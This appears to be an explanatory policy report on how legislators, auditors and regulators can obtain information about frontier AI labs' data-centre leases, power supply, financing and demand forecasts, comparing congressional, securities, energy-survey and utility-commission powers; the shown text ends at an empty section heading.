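# Oversight of frontier AI labs' compute build-out and demand forecasts

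## How AI labs obtain computing capacity, and why outsiders ask about it

Companies that develop AI models need compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres and electricity that run them. They use it to train models (adjusting a model against very large amounts of data until it performs well), to run research experiments, and to serve finished models to customers. The companies with the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs. The compute behind frontier models grows about fivefold a year, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks the industry. At that rate, the labs soon need more data centres than exist, so they sign contracts for sites that have not been built, relying on their own estimates of what they will need when the sites open. Legislators,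 auditors and regulators who oversee the build-out try to learn what the labs have planned, where it is, which estimate justifies it and who pays if the estimate is wrong.

### Megawatts and gigawatts

The industry measures data centres by electrical power. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. One gigawatt is the output of a large nuclear power plant (Quartz, 2026) and roughly the average electricity use of Seattle. Quartz reported that five data centres of at least that size should come online during 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion is for computing hardware and $14 billion is for everything else, including land, buildings and electrical equipment.

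A gigawatt figure can refer to facility power, which is everything a site draws, or to IT power, which is what reaches the computers after cooling and electrical losses. In August 2026 OpenAI signed a 20-year lease on a campus in Pike County, Ohio, on and around a former uranium enrichment plant. The 10 GW in the title of Deutscher (2026), *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, refers to the new energy infrastructure that will support the site. According to OpenAI (2026), the lease covers about 8 GW of IT power. Listing both figures as separate entries would count the same campus twice, using different measures. Neither figure is exactly the campus's facility power, since a power plant's rated output need not match what the site draws.

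Even at the smaller figure of 8 GW, the campus would cost about $350 billion at Epoch AI's average cost, which is consistent with press reports that the site will hold hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. For comparison, Anthropic announced an agreement in April 2026 for up to 5 GW from Amazon, without specifying whether it meant facility or IT power. In November 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reported that the specialist operator TensorWave would supply OpenAI with 457 MW over six years, a deal an order of magnitude smaller but still large by older standards.

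### From an empty site to working chips

Building a gigawatt of computing capacity starts with land, which developers choose mostly for its power supply. Distance from customers matters little. In an example from Epoch AI's guide, a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while a model takes on the order of ten seconds to write a thousand-word answer. Developers therefore go where they can get gas or a large grid connection without years of delay.

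The site then needs power, which can come from the grid, on-site plants, or both. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was to start on its own gas generation and add a grid connection as it grew. The first 800 MW of the Ohio campus, due in 2028, can run largely on existing lines, but everything after that needs new power plants and transmission. Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* describes a proposed line of roughly 50 miles at 765 kilovolts, a voltage that utilities normally reserve for moving bulk power between regions. The line still requires approval from the Ohio Power Siting Board.

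The building can go up before power is available. It needs transformers and switchgear, as well as liquid cooling because AI chips are packed too closely for fans to remove the heat. A standard Nvidia cabinet holds 72 chips and draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a cabinet in an ordinary data centre. A gigawatt of IT power would run somewhat fewer than 10,000 of these cabinets.

Epoch AI, which dates construction from satellite images and permits, assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, and longer if the cooling or power equipment is late. Large sites then open in stages over months or years. Companies also define "operational" differently. Some give the date a site first draws power, and others give the date its computers first work. The stricter definition is safer for an overseer, so this report counts a site as online only when it has power and working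 chips and the customer can use them.

### Who owns the parts

A lab seldom owns this whole chain. Anthropic, for example, has signed leases for capacity that is on other companies' balance sheets. In the first half of 2026 it spent $482 million on property and equipment, while its signed leases that had not yet started came to about $321.4 billion (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

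Several kinds of company help supply AI labs with computing capacity. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle run data centres and rent out the computers in them. At a site in New Mexico, for example, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* lists Oracle as the owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user. Specialist operators do similar work with a narrower range of business, often in buildings that belong to someone else. Landlords, also called developers, provide the site, the permits and the power connection. Chip lessors buy chips and lease them to labs. Lenders provide most of the cash for both landlords and chip lessors. OpenAI's Ohio campus and a group of sites that Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced for Anthropic divide these roles quite differently.

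| Part | OpenAI's campus in Ohio | Anthropic's five sites through Fluidstack |
|---|---|---|
| Land and buildings | SB Energy, a SoftBank company, builds and owns the data centre, partly on federal land | Separate project companies, with developers such as TeraWulf and Cipher behind them |
| Power | SB Energy plans gas plants; the utility AEP Ohio builds the lines at the project's expense | Developers bring the power connection with the site |
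| Chips | Nvidia is the sole supplier; OpenAI's announcement names no buyer | AI XPV Platform, a company formed to buy Google-designed chips and lease them to Anthropic |
| Tenant | OpenAI | Fluidstack, a specialist operator, which supplies Anthropic |
| Backer if the tenant stops paying | Nvidia, for the first 4.25 GW | Google, for Fluidstack's rent |

The announcement of the year's largest lease, in Ohio, left open who would pay for the chips. Hardware makes up about two-thirds of a site's cost, on Epoch AI's averages. There may be an ordinary explanation, since it makes little sense to order chips in 2026 for a building due in 2031. But an overseer who asks only about the lease will miss most of the site's cost.

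### Why the contract comes before the demand

The large sites in Epoch AI's database take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. xAI reportedly built its first Colossus cluster in 122 days after being told it would take two years. The Ohio project, which includes new power plants, is expected to take until 2032.

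These delays are fairly new. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* recounts that developing a frontier model once meant renting a small amount of compute. By the 2020s it meant buying tens of thousands of chips, with long negotiations and delivery times, and further increases require new data centres and chip factories. Each step lengthens the wait between deciding to add capacity and having it.

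A lab cannot simply wait out that interval and sign once its demand is clear, because a site often won't be built unless a tenant has signed. At the five Fluidstack sites, lenders advanced about $15.2 billion before construction began. They lent against the rent that the finished buildings should earn, and would have had far less to lend against without a tenant.

Demand is hard to predict even a few months ahead. Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) rose from roughly $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by the following May, according to Epoch AI. An accurate forecast in late 2025 would have had to allow for a fivefold rise in five months, so it is hard to call a lower one careless. Demand could also fall. Kahn (2026) noted in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that, according to the company's prospectus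 for its stock market listing, much of its revenue comes from customers who may cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), buying too much capacity erodes a lab's margins, while buying too little leaves it unable to serve its customers.

### Announcements, options and commitments

Much of the capacity is still in the future, so the weight a figure deserves depends heavily on whether it reflects an announcement, an option or a commitment. An announcement is a public statement of intent, which a company can drop at little direct cost. An option gives its holder the right, but not the duty, to take more capacity later. A commitment is a contractual duty to pay.

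A single press release can include a commitment, a ceiling, an option and a delivery schedule. Anthropic's agreement with Amazon commits Anthropic to spend more than $100 billion over ten years. "Up to" 5 GW is a ceiling, the right to buy future generations of Amazon's chips is an option, and "nearly 1GW" by the end of 2026 is a delivery schedule, which Amazon may not meet. In Ohio, Nvidia has agreed to support 4.25 GW and holds an option on about 3.75 GW more. OpenAI's own lease is a conditional commitment, because OpenAI starts paying only as completed capacity becomes available, and the development depends on permits, environmental reviews and financing.

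Some plans shrink after they are announced. The developer Crusoe cut its Goodnight data centre in Texas from seven planned buildings to as few as three or four. The Ohio plan includes 9.2 GW of gas generation, but the plant now moving towards a state permit would supply about 2 GW. This doesn't show bad faith, but it means that adding up announced gigawatts will overstate what gets built, by an amount nobody can work out from the announcements.

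### Reasons for outside scrutiny

Some people who want to see these plans are concerned with public money. The Ohio site was on a list of 16 federal properties where the Department of Energy could invite technology companies to build, Newsday reported, so the public is already involved in the project as a landowner. OpenAI has also asked for government to become a long-term buyer of compute. OpenAI (2025) proposed an "American AI Leadership Reserve" in June 2025, under which long-term contracts for compute would raise investors' confidence in American projects. In a May 2026 letter to the leaders of Congress, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, compared such a supply to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve. OpenAI was not requesting a rescue in either case, but a government that buys capacity partly to reassure investors takes on some of the risk that private demand falls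 short, and it would want to know how large that risk is before it signs.

Electricity bills are the most immediate worry for most voters. The power lines for the Ohio campus will cost about $4.2 billion, and if a utility builds lines for a customer who never arrives, other customers may have to cover the cost. OpenAI says that SB Energy will pay for the Ohio lines in full. On November 5, 2026, it also promised "financial assurances" to protect other grid users against cancelled or delayed projects (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*). Two days earlier, voters had approved dozens of ballot measures to scale back or limit AI infrastructure. The promise is substantial, but its value depends on how much of the lines' cost the assurances would cover, and checking that requires figures.

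The compute build-out raises concerns about financial stability because the same few firms act as suppliers, investors and customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each supply Anthropic, invest in it and buy its products. Nvidia sells chips for the Ohio campus, owns part of the landlord and is obliged to pay up to $105 billion if OpenAI defaults. If one lab's forecast proved badly wrong, its suppliers and their lenders could therefore all lose money at once. People disagree about how likely that is, and one company's accounts are not enough to settle the question.

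The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to some countries. To enforce these export controls, officials need to know where the chips are and who is using them. Ownership records are not enough to establish who is using them. According to Epoch AI's guide, outsiders often do not know for sure whose work runs in a data centre, even after it is finished.

Finally, sites under construction give some advance notice of how large future training runs could be. Epoch AI's guide uses as its baseline xAI's Grok 4, a 2025 model trained on chips equivalent to about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100s. If that number grows fivefold a year, it will reach about 2.5 million in two years, and the guide estimates that Microsoft's planned Fairwater site will hold twice as many. A government watching construction could therefore learn a year or more ahead that a run of a given size would be possible,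 but not whether a lab planned one, because the lab might use the chips to serve customers or spread a single run over several sites.

### The labs' case

The labs reply, first, that compute is scarce and that delay hurts them. Anthropic admitted in April 2026 that growth had made its service less reliable at peak hours. *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) reports that by September the two labs were looking for sites of only 20 to 30 MW because the gigawatt projects were running late. Shortages hurt research as well as sales. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Downing (2026) calculated from the prospectus that most of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. A lab that runs short must either turn customers away or postpone experiments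 while its rivals continue theirs. If disclosure rules slowed the signing of compute deals, the labs that had to follow them would face that choice.

The second argument is about confidentiality, and it is stronger than it may look. Anthropic's main suppliers are also its competitors. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports the company's warning to investors that these suppliers could put their own needs first, and that they might "gain insight" into its compute requirements and use it in their own strategies. A published forecast would give every other rival the same insight, and would let landlords see how badly the lab needed the next site. Security is also a concern, because a gigawatt project brings thousands of workers from many firms onto the site.

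The argument for secrecy is weak for a site's location and rough size, because cooling equipment on this scale is visible in satellite images. OpenAI has now pledged to stop using non-disclosure agreements with local officials and to publish construction plans before work begins, though it reserves "narrow protections" for security information, trade secrets and competitively sensitive material. Investors want much of the same information a regulator would want. A Morningstar analyst hoped Anthropic's prospectus would show how much of its 2027 and 2028 capacity was under contract, how much was under construction, when it would have power and what a delay would cost.

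The two sides conflict most over the demand forecast. OpenAI wrote that it sized the Ohio lease on its "projected long-term needs" but gave no number. That number is probably the most sensitive item in the arrangement, and an outsider would need it to judge whether 8 GW is too much. Showing it to a regulator in confidence would address most of the worry about rivals learning it, provided the regulator could keep it secret and had the legal power to ask for it.

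## Choosing a legal power: who can demand which answers

Congressional committees have the broadest power to question a frontier lab. They can compel documents and testimony about its sites, contracts and forecasts, but normally only when the majority party agrees. Other bodies have narrower powers. For example, a state utility commission can question the utility that will serve a data centre, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, can make a listed company publish its large commitments. Overseers often start with a letter because sending one requires no legal power.

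### A senator's letter

On January 28, 2026, Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and asked for answers by February 13. Only Warren signed the letter, which her office published (Senator Warren's office, 2026).

Many of her questions about OpenAI's business concerned its forecast. She asked for projected revenue for every year from 2025 to 2032, its sources, and the improvements in AI models that the projections assumed. She also asked what OpenAI would do if its models stopped improving and the expected customers did not appear. She had narrower questions about ChatGPT subscriptions, including whether any plan was profitable on January 1, 2026.

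Warren asked what spending OpenAI had committed to over the next twelve months, how it would finance that spending, and what the terms of each announced partnership were. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had suggested that the company might pull back on investment if it ran into difficulty. Warren asked whether that would apply to deals already made or only to future ones.

Warren's remaining questions were about public support. In an October 2025 letter, OpenAI had asked the White House to extend a 35% tax credit, originally meant for chip factories, to AI data centres. The following month, Friar agreed in an interview that she was proposing a federal backstop for chip investment. A day later, Altman wrote that OpenAI did not want government guarantees for its data centres. Warren asked whether the company stood by its October letter and what help it had requested. She also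 asked for the dates, participants and a summary of any talks with the government about loan guarantees.

Her letter included a calculation that OpenAI's commitments exceeded its expected revenue by up to $300 billion, but she did not ask where the capacity would be, how many megawatts it would draw or when it would come online. Complete answers would have told her a lot about OpenAI's finances but very little about its building programme.

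OpenAI had no legal duty to answer Warren's letter, because a senator acting alone cannot compel a private company to respond. It is unclear whether OpenAI replied, since a company can answer such a letter privately and neither side has to publish the reply. Warren noted that David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, had not answered a related letter she had sent ten weeks earlier. Federal law punishes false statements in a committee's investigation even when the speaker is not under oath, but an inquiry by one member probably falls outside that rule.

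A letter can achieve more when it goes to an agency with its own powers. Warren and Josh Hawley, a Republican, also wrote to the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), press accounts of the agency's reply indicated that it was moving towards a mandatory national survey of data centres. In November the agency proposed a national survey but did not say whether companies would have to respond.

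### Questions about gas plants

On March 13, 2026, Democratic senators Sheldon Whitehouse, Martin Heinrich and Chris Van Hollen wrote to Altman about plans to run data centres in Texas, New Mexico and Ohio on new gas plants. They listed four projects totalling 13 GW, most of it in Ohio. The letter is on the website of the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2026), but the committee as a body did not send it.

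The senators gave OpenAI two weeks to respond to seven "interrogatories and document requests". In a lawsuit, interrogatories are written questions that the other side must answer under oath. The senators' use of the word had no legal effect, so OpenAI was free to ignore their questions, as it was free to ignore Warren's.

The senators asked why OpenAI had chosen gas, whether it would capture 90% of the carbon dioxide, and which turbine types it planned to use. They requested any analysis that compared the plants with a goal of net-zero emissions by 2050. They also asked for the expected rate of return and whether cleaner options would make the project fail financially.

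Warren had asked about OpenAI's finances but not about any particular site. The gas letter named the sites, but none of its questions covered how much compute the company needed. Even with full answers to both, an overseer could not have connected a given campus to the forecast that justified it.

The senators could have found some of the answers elsewhere. A large gas plant normally needs an air permit, and the application describes the turbines. SB Energy plans the gas plants in Ohio, so it probably holds the engineering documents. Overseers will sometimes need to question a company other than the lab.

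### Subpoenas and sworn testimony

A subpoena is a legal order to produce documents or appear as a witness. Both chambers of Congress give their committees, but not individual members, the power to issue one. A House committee can issue a subpoena by majority vote or let its chair do so. Senate committees set their own procedures, which commonly require a majority vote or an agreement between the chair and the ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. The minority therefore cannot issue a subpoena alone. Whitehouse and Heinrich were ranking members when they signed the gas letter, so they could ask in a more official tone than other senators but could not compel a reply.

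If a company defies a subpoena, the full chamber can vote to hold it in contempt and refer the matter to the Justice Department, which decides whether to prosecute. An individual convicted of contempt faces up to a year in prison. Congress can also ask a court to order compliance. Both routes are slow, and most disputes end in negotiation over which documents the company will hand over and when.

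Sworn testimony is especially useful for examining forecasts. A company can easily answer a written question about what happens if model capability plateaus with a paragraph of generalities. In a hearing or a deposition (an interview under oath, usually in private), committee staff can ask which scenario the board saw, who prepared it and what it assumed about prices. An executive who knowingly gives false answers risks prosecution for perjury.

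A lab has good reason to be wary of a congressional subpoena, because commercial secrecy is not in itself a legal defence against one. Committees often agree to keep sensitive papers private, but they can later publish them, and rivals would then see the lab's forecast. A committee that wants frank answers would do better to settle confidentiality terms before it asks for the documents.

The November 2026 midterm elections determine which party chairs the committees in each chamber from January 2027. A Democratic majority in the Senate would put Whitehouse and Heinrich in line to replace the Republican chairs, Shelley Moore Capito and Mike Lee. If Democrats won only the House, both senators would be in the minority, but House committees could take up their questions. Before the election, Heinrich promised to make stopping data centres from shifting infrastructure costs onto other customers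 a top priority if he became chair, according to E&E News' *Heinrich releases data center energy plan*.

The letters do not gain legal force when control changes. A new chair could seek the same answers by subpoena, but the committee would have to issue one. House committee subpoenas expire at the end of each Congress. The Senate regards itself as a continuing body, so its subpoenas are less likely to lapse when a Congress ends.

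The minority has an unusual right to information from federal agencies. A 1928 law directs an agency to provide it when any seven members of the House oversight committee, or any five members of its Senate counterpart, ask. Courts have not settled whether the members can enforce such a request. The law doesn't apply to private companies, but it could cover an agency's records of talks with OpenAI.

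### National audit offices

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. It gives priority to work required by law and to requests from committee leaders, including ranking members, so it is one of the few bodies that the minority party can prompt to investigate. It has a legal right to federal agencies' records and can go to court if an agency refuses.

GAO can generally examine a private company's records only where a law, contract or other agreement gives it access, as with many federal contractors. For OpenAI's Ohio campus, which lies partly on federal land, GAO could examine the Department of Energy's terms for the land and any risk the government had accepted. It would have no general right to see OpenAI's lease with SB Energy, or the projection of "long-term needs" behind it, unless the department had them on file.

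The UK's National Audit Office (NAO) works similarly. It examines whether public bodies have spent money economically, efficiently and effectively, and reports to Parliament. Its rights to documents extend to some contractors and grant recipients, but it cannot question the merits of a policy objective. It could therefore investigate whether ministers got good value from supporting an AI data centre, but not whether Britain should support one. Neither audit office would have much to examine if a lab built a data centre without public money.

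GAO audit reports take months and are usually public, with sensitive material left out. An audit suits Warren's questions about public support better than a letter to Altman. If OpenAI met officials to discuss loan guarantees, the agencies should have records of the dates and participants, and GAO can demand those records without OpenAI's cooperation.

### Securities filings and competition orders

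Companies that sell shares to the American public must publish audited accounts and disclose information that would matter to a reasonable investor. Anyone can read these disclosures, and a company that misleads investors risks penalties and lawsuits. SEC rules also require a listed company to discuss its material cash needs for the next twelve months and beyond, including those from contracts. Warren asked OpenAI for very similar information about its commitments. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was listed when she wrote, so neither had to disclose this publicly to investors. Anthropic's later prospectus did disclose large lease and compute obligations.

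A stock market listing would not have answered her question about revenue to 2032, because SEC rules do not require companies to publish forecasts. The rules also do not require companies to list their sites or state their computing capacity in megawatts. A company must file some of its most important contracts, but it can redact terms that are not material and that it treats as confidential. Outsiders can sometimes learn about a private lab's contracts from listed partners such as Oracle or Nvidia, but those companies disclose what matters to their own investors, which may be a single total covering many customers.

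The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, has a stronger tool for examining partnership terms. Under section 6(b) of its founding statute, it can order companies to answer detailed questions even when it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic about investments and partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. Its staff published a report a year later.

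The answers were compulsory, but the FTC could publish only what would not expose trade secrets. The law allows the agency to pass confidential material to a congressional committee. For an overseer who wants to compare the terms of several partnerships, this is probably the best existing power short of a subpoena. But the commission has to choose to act, and the 2024 study examined competition between companies rather than whether their demand forecasts were sound.

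### Energy surveys and statistical secrecy

The EIA has stated that no existing source comprehensively measures how much electricity American data centres use. In March 2026 the agency launched three voluntary pilot studies, in Texas, in Washington state, and in Northern Virginia together with Washington, DC. It identified 196 companies operating data centres in those areas and set out to collect information on their energy sources, electricity use, servers, cooling and sites.

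On November 27, 2026, the EIA proposed a permanent annual survey, Form EIA-872. Voltgrid News reported that it would cover every US data centre with an IT design capacity of at least 1 MW, or about 1,400 respondents by the agency's estimate. A campus whose buildings share power and cooling would also have to file, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (商傳媒, 2026). Comments are open until January 26, 2027, and the EIA intends to run the survey later that year, after the White House budget office approves the form.

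The notice leaves open whether companies must respond. The EIA has legal authority to make energy surveys mandatory and does so for many of them, so it could still require responses to this one. Cost is a weak objection, because the agency estimates a total of $1,158,268 a year, or about $830 per response, whereas a data centre at the 1 MW threshold costs tens of millions of dollars to build. Confidentiality is a more serious objection.

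The EIA plans to collect the data under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018. Under this law, an agency that collects information for statistical purposes cannot use it for anything else, or release it in a form that identifies the respondent, without the respondent's consent. An official who deliberately breaks this rule can face up to five years in prison. The EIA would publish only aggregate figures, so a regulator could not use one company's return to set that company's electricity rates. A committee that requested OpenAI's return could expect the EIA to refuse.

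This secrecy makes the survey useless for checking a particular site, but it probably makes the national totals more reliable. Companies have less reason to withhold or distort answers that nobody can use against them.

The larger gap for oversight is that each year's form would collect data for the year before. The first part of OpenAI's Ohio campus is due in 2028, so its electricity use would first enter the survey in 2029, well after OpenAI, SB Energy and the utility had made their main decisions. The form may ask about a site's design capacity, which would give some idea of its room to grow, but the survey does not cover sites that companies have planned but not yet built.

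The European Union already runs a compulsory scheme of this type. Its Energy Efficiency Directive and a 2024 regulation require operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power, half the proposed American threshold, to report to a European database every year. They report installed power, energy and water use, renewable electricity and reuse of waste heat. Data centres used only for defence or civil protection are exempt. The European Commission publishes totals and keeps each site's figures confidential.

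The European scheme imposes a clear duty to report and covers a wider set of environmental measures, but its annual figures also describe the previous year. An overseer could use either survey to check whether past projections of electricity use were too high, but not to find out what a lab expects to need in 2030.

### The energy law of December 2026

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which Congress passed on December 1, 2026, mainly speeds up permits for energy and infrastructure projects, but it also imposes a reporting requirement on utilities. Capito, Heinrich, Lee and Whitehouse introduced it on September 30, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026). Two of the three senators who signed the gas letter therefore helped write a compulsory measure within nine months of signing it,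 working with committee chairs who had the subpoena powers the two senators lacked.

The sponsors then put a revised text into an unrelated tax bill. That November substitute, the U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), places "Ratepayer protection" in section 2107, among its provisions on electricity transmission. The Senate passed the bill 62 to 33 on November 19. The House passed it 249 to 176 on December 1 (Boudreaux, *Federal bill boosting energy grid, data center buildout heads to Trump's desk*, 2026), and President Trump signed it on December 3 (White House, *President Trump Signs Landmark Permitting Reform to Cut Energy Bills*, 2026).

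The law directs federal regulators to make large data centres pay for their electricity and for the grid upgrades they need. Utilities must also separately report their electricity sales to data centres, according to a fact sheet described in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026). 商傳媒 adds that the EIA must revise its existing Form 861 to include computing loads.

Utilities report their sales, revenue and customer numbers each year on Form 861. The EIA publishes much of this data for each utility, so the new figures could reveal more than the totals from Form EIA-872. If a small utility serves one very large data centre, its figure might be close to the figure for that site alone. How much the data reveals will depend on how the EIA designs the form and whether it withholds figures that would identify a customer.

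The duty falls on the utility, so the law does not require a lab to explain its forecast or its contracts. Reported sales also cover only past purchases. A site that generates its own power, as OpenAI's Abilene campus was to do at first, buys less or no electricity from a utility, so sales figures would understate its consumption.

Congress may soon change the cost rule. On December 3 the Senate passed another bill, S. 5848, without a recorded vote. The bill would exempt data centres that mainly provide internet access or communications services from paying for some grid upgrades. Johnson (2026), who opposes the bill in *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole*, expected the House to vote on it around December 8, when it would need a two-thirds majority. The environmental law group Earthjustice warned that the exemption might extend to cloud computing and to services such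 as ChatGPT and Claude, but acknowledged that its effect was uncertain. As Johnson describes it, the exemption applies to the payment rule but not to the duty to report sales.

### The register of loads of 50 MW or more

A register of large electricity users could help an overseer see further ahead than a survey of past sales would. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate electricity transmission, has approved a proposal requiring utilities to report users of 50 MW or more to a large-load register, 商傳媒 reported. Its report links the rule to PJM, the grid operator for a region that runs from the mid-Atlantic coast to parts of Illinois and includes Ohio. It is unclear whether the rule applies elsewhere, so an overseer outside PJM's territory should not assume that local utilities must report.

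The register would be most useful if it followed each project over time. The Department of Energy told FERC in an October 2026 filing that tracking whether a project enters service, or "is delayed, reduced, or cancelled", would help assign the cost of new power plants to the customers responsible (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). An overseer of AI labs needs the same history, because a list of only new requests would keep counting projects that developers had abandoned.

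Even a well-kept register may not name the lab that uses a site, because utilities know the company that applied for the connection, which is often a landlord or a project company. An entry for the Ohio campus under SB Energy's name, for example, would not show that OpenAI was the tenant. The 50 MW threshold excludes ordinary offices and small data centres, but it would also miss the 20 to 30 MW sites that OpenAI and Anthropic were seeking in September.

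Separately, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes technical standards for the grid, has proposed rules to keep the grid stable, which would apply to data centres of 50 MW or more that connect at 100 kilovolts or above. FERC has yet to decide on them.

### State utility commissions

State utility commissions approve the rates of most privately owned utilities and often decide whether they can build new plants and lines. They have little direct authority over a lab, but they can require the utility to explain what a data centre has asked for, what it has signed and what other customers will pay if it never arrives. In a formal case, consumer advocates and other parties can send the utility written questions, and the commission can order it to answer. Anyone who wants to see confidential details normally has to sign a nondisclosure agreement.

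Commissions and state legislatures can also make large customers provide information as a condition of service. A 2025 Texas law requires users of 75 MW or more to disclose whether they have made a similar request for service elsewhere in the state that could lead them to change or withdraw the current one. Developers must disclose these plans before the utility builds anything.

Many states are considering special rates and contract terms for large loads, known as large-load tariffs, partly to deter speculative projects. Martucci (2026) reports in *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* that public opposition, changing state policies and the way utilities make money have complicated the effort. Utilities generally earn a return on what they build, so they have little reason to doubt a customer who asks for a lot of power.

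A commission usually sees only the requests made in its own state, so it may know one in detail without knowing that the same developer has asked for power in three other states. Sites that rely on their own generation may also avoid most of the commission's scrutiny.

### Conditions on subsidies and permits

An agency can ask a company for information as a condition of giving it land, money or a permit. The company is free to refuse, but then it doesn't get the benefit. Such conditions are therefore one of the few practical ways to obtain a lab's own forecast without a subpoena.

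The Commerce Department did something similar with chip manufacturers when it offered subsidies under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. It required applicants to submit detailed financial projections, and companies that received more than $150 million in direct funding had to agree to share part of any returns that greatly exceeded those projections. Warren's last question to Altman was whether OpenAI would share its gains from public support. A grant agreement can require a company to do so, and to report delays, changes of tenant and cuts to planned capacity.

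The agency has to set these terms before it signs, because afterwards the company has much less reason to agree to them. It should also limit what it requests, because someone could seek a forecast in government files through a public records request. US law protects confidential commercial information, but the company and the agency may disagree about what qualifies. A lab that doubted the protection might decline the subsidy or submit a forecast written for the agency instead of the one it uses internally.

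Permits are a better source of physical facts. An air permit application describes generators and expected emissions, and a request to build a power line describes its route and purpose. Much of this information is public. Federal environmental reviews can also describe a project's size and effects, but BAAJA may make these reviews rarer. As introduced, the bill extended the list of actions that do not count as "major federal actions", the category that triggers a review. The bill could therefore leave the public with fewer documents about individual projects, even though it would make utilities report more.

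### The proposal to report planned clusters

The United States came closest to a direct duty to report planned AI capacity in September 2024. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, proposed that companies report every quarter on large computing clusters that they had or planned to acquire within six months. The rule also covered the training of very large models. A cluster counted if its chips were linked by very fast networks and could in theory perform more than 10^20 operations per second for AI training. Nvidia's H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at a precision common in training, so the threshold was roughly

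10^20 ÷ 10^15 = 100,000 chips,

about the size of the cluster that Epoch AI takes as its baseline for Grok 4.

The bureau was acting on President Biden's October 2023 executive order. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the government powers over industry for national defence, including the power to collect information. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the bureau had issued a final rule, and the proposal lapsed. The revocation left the Act in place, but critics would probably object to a new attempt to use it this way, as they did at the time, on the grounds that Congress did not intend an emergency defence law to support routine reporting by AI companies.

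The proposal would have identified the company that had the cluster, which an energy survey does not publish and a grid register may not record. But its horizon was only six months, and large sites take much longer to build, so the government would often have learned of a cluster when the building was nearly finished. That would have left time to prepare for a large training run, but not to question the lease or the power lines.

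Bills in Congress would go further. S. 4559, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced in May 2026, would let the energy secretary require data-centre operators to submit data on energy, water, commissioning dates and AI demand, according to the legislative summary site PolicyRisk. The government would protect confidential business information from public release. Of the measures described here, this is the most direct attempt to obtain a demand forecast under a standing rule, but it applies to the operator, which may know only what its tenant has ordered. Another congressional proposal would have operators report on "prospective and expanded data centers" and give affected local governments access to the reports. Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

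### Matching questions to powers

For most of the questions in the two letters, an overseer has a better option than writing to the lab.

| Question | Power most likely to get an answer | Must someone answer? | Who sees the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the site and how large is it? | Building, air and power-line permits; the large-load register where it applies | Yes, the applicant or utility | Permits are mostly public; access to the register is unclear |
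| Which generators will it use? | Air permit application | Yes, the applicant | Mostly public |
| How much electricity did data centres use last year? | Form 861 and the proposed Form EIA-872 | Utilities must file Form 861; the EIA has not said whether EIA-872 will be mandatory | The public sees utility figures or national totals |
| Has the developer requested the same power elsewhere? | State law or utility commission rule, as in Texas | Yes, within that state | The utility, and the commission if it asks |
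| Who pays for the grid if the customer never arrives? | State utility commission; FERC for interstate transmission | Yes, the utility | Public, except for confidential terms |
| What must the lab pay in the next twelve months? | Securities filing if the lab is listed; committee subpoena if it is private | Yes | The public, or the committee |
| What are the terms of each partnership? | FTC order or committee subpoena | Yes | The FTC or the committee; the public sees a summary at most |
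| What public support has the lab requested? | GAO review of agency records | Yes, the agencies | Congress, and usually the public |
| What revenue does the lab project to 2032, and what is its plan if capability plateaus? | Committee subpoena or a condition on a subsidy | Yes under a subpoena; under a condition, only if the lab wants the subsidy | The committee or agency, normally in confidence |
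| What return does the lab expect from a site? | Committee subpoena or a condition on a subsidy | As above | The committee or agency, normally in confidence |

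## Counting planned capacity and finding where it is

Permits, utility filings and contracts describe different parts of the same data centre, often under different names and in different units. An overseer can combine them in a capacity register, a dated list of sites with the size, status, owner, user and source for each. Official surveys and the large-load register can supply some of the entries, but none tracks a campus from announcement to use by a named lab.

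### What to record for each site

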